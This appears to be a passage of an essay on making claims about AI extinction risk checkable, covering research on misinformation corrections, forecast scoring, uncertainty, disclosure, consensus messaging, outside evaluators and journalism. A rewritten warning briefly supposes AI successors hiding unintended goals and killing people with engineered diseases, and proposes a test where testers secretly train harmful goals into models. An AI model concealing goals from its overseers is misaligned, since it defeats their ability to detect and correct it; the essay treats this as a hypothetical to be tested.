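|---|---|---|
| Educate prominent speakers | Prevention | Conjecture, modelled on climate briefings for television weather forecasters |
| Make false claims costly to a speaker's reputation | Prevention | A field experiment on American politicians |
| Put pressure on companies that mislead people | Prevention | Conjecture from environmental advertising and a staff protest at Google |
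| Steer journalists towards questions that are really open | Prevention | Conjecture from news coverage of tobacco and climate |
| Make companies legally liable | Prevention | A court ruling against tobacco companies |
| Build expert agreement and publicise it | Correction | Surveys and experiments on climate change |
| Address people's motives for believing a false claim | Correction | Climate research and experiments on self-worth |
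| Warn people about a false claim before they hear it | Correction | Experiments on misinformation in general |
| Explain in detail why a claim is false | Correction | Classroom studies |

None of this evidence is about superintelligence, and climate research supplies most of it for only two of the nine strategies. Baum gives priority to the strategies for prevention, which have the least evidence behind them and which he admits are more speculative. The best evidence for any of them comes from an experiment in which researchers warned randomly chosen state legislators that a fact-checker could damage their reputations. Those legislators were less likely to make false statements afterwards. Baum doubts that the law would help much, because courts take years and nobody can yet prove most claims about superintelligence true or false.

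### Whether corrections really fail

Later research supports part of Baum's pessimism. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* (Prike, Blackley and colleagues, 2023) reports that corrections usually work, but only partly. In the experiments in *You don’t have to tell a story!*, the effect of corrections also faded with time. In *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation*, people who read a correction that only hinted at the error and gave no alternative explanation relied on the false information as much as people who read no correction.

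Speakers can probably say "X is false" without strengthening people's belief in X, though Baum warned of this danger and advised them to avoid it. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020), in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, noted that earlier studies had found little evidence of the effect. Prike and colleagues then gave people corrections of claims they had never heard, in three experiments with 1,156 participants. The corrections did not backfire immediately or a week later. There were some mixed signs of backfiring when the researchers chose stories that made people distrust the correction, so the risk may be greater for an AI company correcting a rumour about itself than for a university.

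Psychologists still disagree about whether correcting false scientific claims works. *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation* (Chan and Albarracín, 2023) concluded that corrections did not work on average. *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Butler, DeGutis and colleagues, 2025) disputes this. Data Colada, a blog that checks research methods, illustrates the problem with the 2023 analysis by describing a dieter who wanted to lose ten pounds and lost five. Averaging the five pounds lost with the five not lost would suggest that the diet did nothing.

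Averaging can hide the effect of a correction. Suppose a false claim raises the share of people who believe something from 20% to 60%, and a correction brings it down to 40%. Belief in the corrected group is 20 points lower than among people who saw no correction, and 20 points higher than among people who never heard the claim. Averaging the two differences gives zero, although the correction reversed half the increase. Chan and Albarracin (2025) have defended their analysis in a reply, but both sides see value in detail. Chan recommends detailed corrections that keep politics out of the subject, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Research identifies factors that make correcting misinformation about science more successful*.

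A simpler reason to prefer prevention is that a correction may never reach the people who need it. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* points out that people tend to avoid information that contradicts their beliefs.

### The trouble with the word "misinformation"

Baum uses "misinformation" both for claims that are plainly false, such as Steven Pinker's 2018 statement that, as far as he knew, nobody was trying to build AGI, and for claims that may later turn out to be false. By this definition, one side of the debate over whether superintelligence will be built must be spreading misinformation, but nobody knows which.

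Baum recognises the difficulty and tries not to take sides, but some of his strategies could do harm if people used them before the answer was known. For example, he suggests that conference places and research money could make AI researchers more comfortable saying that superintelligence is possible, provided that this is correct. If funders rewarded researchers for agreeing, the researchers' agreement would be much weaker evidence for the claim.

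Making claims checkable avoids this problem, because nobody has to know in advance whether a claim is true.

### One warning, rewritten

Take the warning "AI will probably kill us all soon". Nobody could ever show that it was wrong, because "soon" has no end. A speaker who tries to make it precise may also find that she doesn't believe it. "Probably" means more than 50%, while the estimate from Hubinger that alarmed so many people in September 2026 was "more than 10%". Suppose she settles on this instead:

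> I think there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone by the end of 2036. I expect companies to let AI systems design their successors. Some of those successors may hide goals that nobody intended, and use engineered diseases to kill us. I will lower my estimate to 4% if, by the end of 2028, companies' safety teams can find nine in ten of the harmful goals that outside testers secretly train into some models.

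| What she added | What a listener can now check |
|---|---|
| A date | Whether she moves it later, and how her forecast compares with others for the same period |
| A probability | Whether it fits what she asks people to do, and how good her judgement is over many forecasts |
| A mechanism | Whether specialists find each step plausible |
| An observation that would count against it | How the claim is doing eight years before the deadline |

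The date matters because forecasts for different periods can look further apart than they are. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) contrasts a group of forecasters who gave a 30.5% chance of catastrophe with a study that gave a 0.38% chance of extinction, which is eighty times lower. But the first figure is the chance that most of humanity dies by 2200, and the second is the chance of extinction by the end of this century. If the first risk builds up evenly, the chance by 2100 is about 15%, and the gap shrinks to about fortyfold. In the same article, the philosopher Carissa Véliz says predictions vary so much "because we are clueless", and she may be right, since a fortyfold gap is still huge.

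A probability allows other people to score the forecaster. A common method is the Brier score, which counts the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

score = (forecast − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 10% chance scores 0.01 if it doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does. She can expect the best average score by reporting the chance she actually believes. If she believes it is 30%, she can expect an average score of 0.21 if she says so, 0.27 if she says 5%, and 0.46 if she says 80%. Public scores would also create the damage to reputation that Baum wants, without anyone having to decide beforehand who is wrong.

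Judging her accuracy takes many forecasts, though, so she would have to build her record on nearer-term events than extinction. If she gives twenty events a 10% chance each and her estimates are right, about two should happen, but by luck it could easily be none or four.

She can also show how she arrived at her 10%:

- 50% that systems far more capable than people exist by 2036
- 50% that, if so, some of them have harmful goals that nobody detects
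- 40% that, if so, they manage to kill everyone

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 10%

Suppose a speaker gives a probability for each step in her argument and arrives at a total of 10%. A virologist who thinks the last probability should be 4% can accept the others and arrive at 1%, and both then know that they disagree only about that step. This method has a weakness, because people can choose a total first and invent steps to fit it. But if the speaker accepts the virologist's correction and still says 10%, listeners will learn that her number did not come from those steps.

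Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI existential risk and found many bold claims with little support. They argue that nobody can prove or disprove such futures, only judge how plausible they are. They are right about extinction as a whole, but the speaker's test of hidden goals would have a result by 2028.

That test also imposes a discipline on her. Her estimate today has to be the average of the estimates she expects to hold after the result, weighted by how likely each result is. If she gives the safety teams a 40% chance of succeeding, she must be ready to raise her estimate to 14% if they fail:

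0.4 × 4% + 0.6 × 14% = 10%

A speaker contradicts herself if she says that both success and failure would increase her fears, and so does a doubter who would feel reassured either way. A doubter who puts the risk at 1% should also say what would raise that estimate.

### Admitting uncertainty without losing trust

Speakers may worry that people will trust them less if they admit how unsure they are. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this fear in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In their first experiment, 1,122 people read about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only a single figure, while others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 unemployed people, or a sentence saying that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

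When van der Bles and colleagues pooled this with three similar experiments, for 4,249 participants in all, the range did much less damage than the sentence:

| How the text expressed uncertainty | Change in trust in the number | Change in trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | −0.15 standard deviations | −0.03 |
| A sentence in words | −0.55 | −0.21 |

They also ran a test on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers. Showing some of them a range of 3.7% to 4.1% around an unemployment rate of 3.9% did not significantly reduce their trust in the figure or in the statisticians. Adding only the word "estimated" made no clear difference either, but readers hardly seemed to notice that it implied any uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger experiment with 10,519 people,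 in which a range around COVID-19 figures slightly lowered trust in the number but not in its source.

These results suggest that an AI forecaster should say "10%, though I could defend anything from 2% to 30%" rather than "we are very uncertain". But the experiments were about measurements of the present, mostly from official sources, whereas a forecast of extinction is a guess. Van der Bles and colleagues note that people generally dislike uncertainty when they make decisions about the future, so they may react less calmly to a range around such a forecast.

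### Declaring an interest

A speaker who says she owns shares in an AI company gives listeners a reason to discount her claims. In *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us* (O'Connell, 2026), a newspaper columnist who thinks apocalyptic talk helps the industry attract investment tells readers that Anthropic owes him money from a settlement. Readers can then judge whether this affects his argument.

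Even when speakers disclose a financial interest, listeners may not know how much to discount their claims, and the disclosure can make the advice worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Among advisers who earned more when the guesses were high, those who had to disclose this exaggerated more than those who did not, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough. The experimenters thought that disclosure might make advisers feel free to exaggerate. An AI executive who mentions his shares might similarly feel that he has done enough.

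Formal declarations also miss some interests. Baum declared no conflict of interest and no outside funding for his paper. But in its newsletter, his institute tells readers that it depends on their support to reduce the risk of global catastrophe. This isn't improper, but donors to such an institute are probably more worried about catastrophe than most people. A useful declaration would cover donations, book sales and jobs as well as shares, and sceptics should make one too.

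### What a joint statement can hide

Baum wants experts to reach agreement and then publicise it. This strategy relies on what psychologists call the gateway belief model. According to *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (2015), it works in two steps:

1. People learn how many scientists agree, and become more likely to believe that climate change is real, caused by humans and worrying.
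2. Because they believe this, they support action against it more strongly.

The experiment is good evidence for the first step because it randomly varied what people learned about scientific agreement. It is weaker evidence for the second step because it did not randomly vary people's beliefs about the climate. *Influences of study design on the effectiveness of consensus messaging* notes that most of the research concerns climate change, usually with the message that 97% of climate scientists agree, and that some researchers doubt whether the findings apply to other topics.

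There is no consensus figure for AI extinction, because the researchers Grace and her colleagues surveyed disagreed about the risk. An honest speaker would have to report that disagreement, which might mainly persuade people that experts don't know.

Joint statements can hide disagreement among their signatories. The 2023 statement that compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war did this by giving no probability. Organisers could ask each signatory for a probability and a date and publish all the answers, though they would probably collect fewer signatures.

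### Letting outsiders look

An independent evaluator can test a company's claims about its own model, as the AI Security Institute did for Mythos. But an evaluator who tests only the finished model is limited to what the company chooses to provide.

In an essay of 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company. Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this, according to the news agency ANI. Embedded evaluators could watch a model during training and learn about accidents that the company might prefer not to disclose. They could also run the test for hidden goals described in the rewritten warning.

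These promises were voluntary, and in early October they were still too new to judge by results. Evaluators who depend on a company for access, and perhaps for their salaries, have a reason not to annoy it. Their reports would be more credible if someone else chose and paid the evaluators, and if they could publish without the company's permission. Even then, evaluators could only tell the public how models behave and how well a company controls them, not whether AI could kill everyone.

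### What journalists could ask

Most people hear about AI risk from journalists, who often rely on the industry. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) examined 760 articles from British news outlets. Nearly 60% were about companies' products, announcements or initiatives, and a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. The study is old and did not measure how hard reporters questioned those sources, but it fits Prospect's complaint that journalists in September 2026 seldom asked where the estimates of extinction came from.

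Reporters can also distort a careful claim. The Irish Times article seems to have combined Coxon's deadline with Hubinger's probability, which was for the next ten years. The article says one whistleblower put the chance that everyone will be dead by the 2030 World Cup at more than 10%. If a 10% risk builds up evenly over ten years, the risk by that tournament is only about 4%.

Careful claims can still attract attention. Hubinger's estimate made headlines with a number in it, although the time period got lost. A speaker can reduce this risk by putting the date and the probability in one short sentence and leaving the reasoning for people who want it. Bareis and colleagues say that drastic scenarios catch the media's interest, and they are probably right, although they did not measure it. A precise claim can still describe a drastic scenario, as the rewritten warning does by keeping the statement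 that AI might kill everyone.

Baum notes that journalists misled people about tobacco and climate change by giving both sides equal space when one was clearly right. He suggests that they cover open questions instead, such as how governments should regulate superintelligence. But whether superintelligence is possible or dangerous is also an open question, and leaving it out would favour people who are already convinced. Inviting one guest who expects extinction and one who laughs at it may also mislead viewers into thinking that most experts hold one of those two views. A presenter could mention that the median researcher in the Grace survey gave a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

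In *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, Linehan (2026) complained that coverage of the debate leaves readers "uncomfortably short on answers". Although nobody has the answer, reporters can ask anyone who offers a percentage what period it covers, how they arrived at it and what would change it. They can also report when a speaker has no reply.
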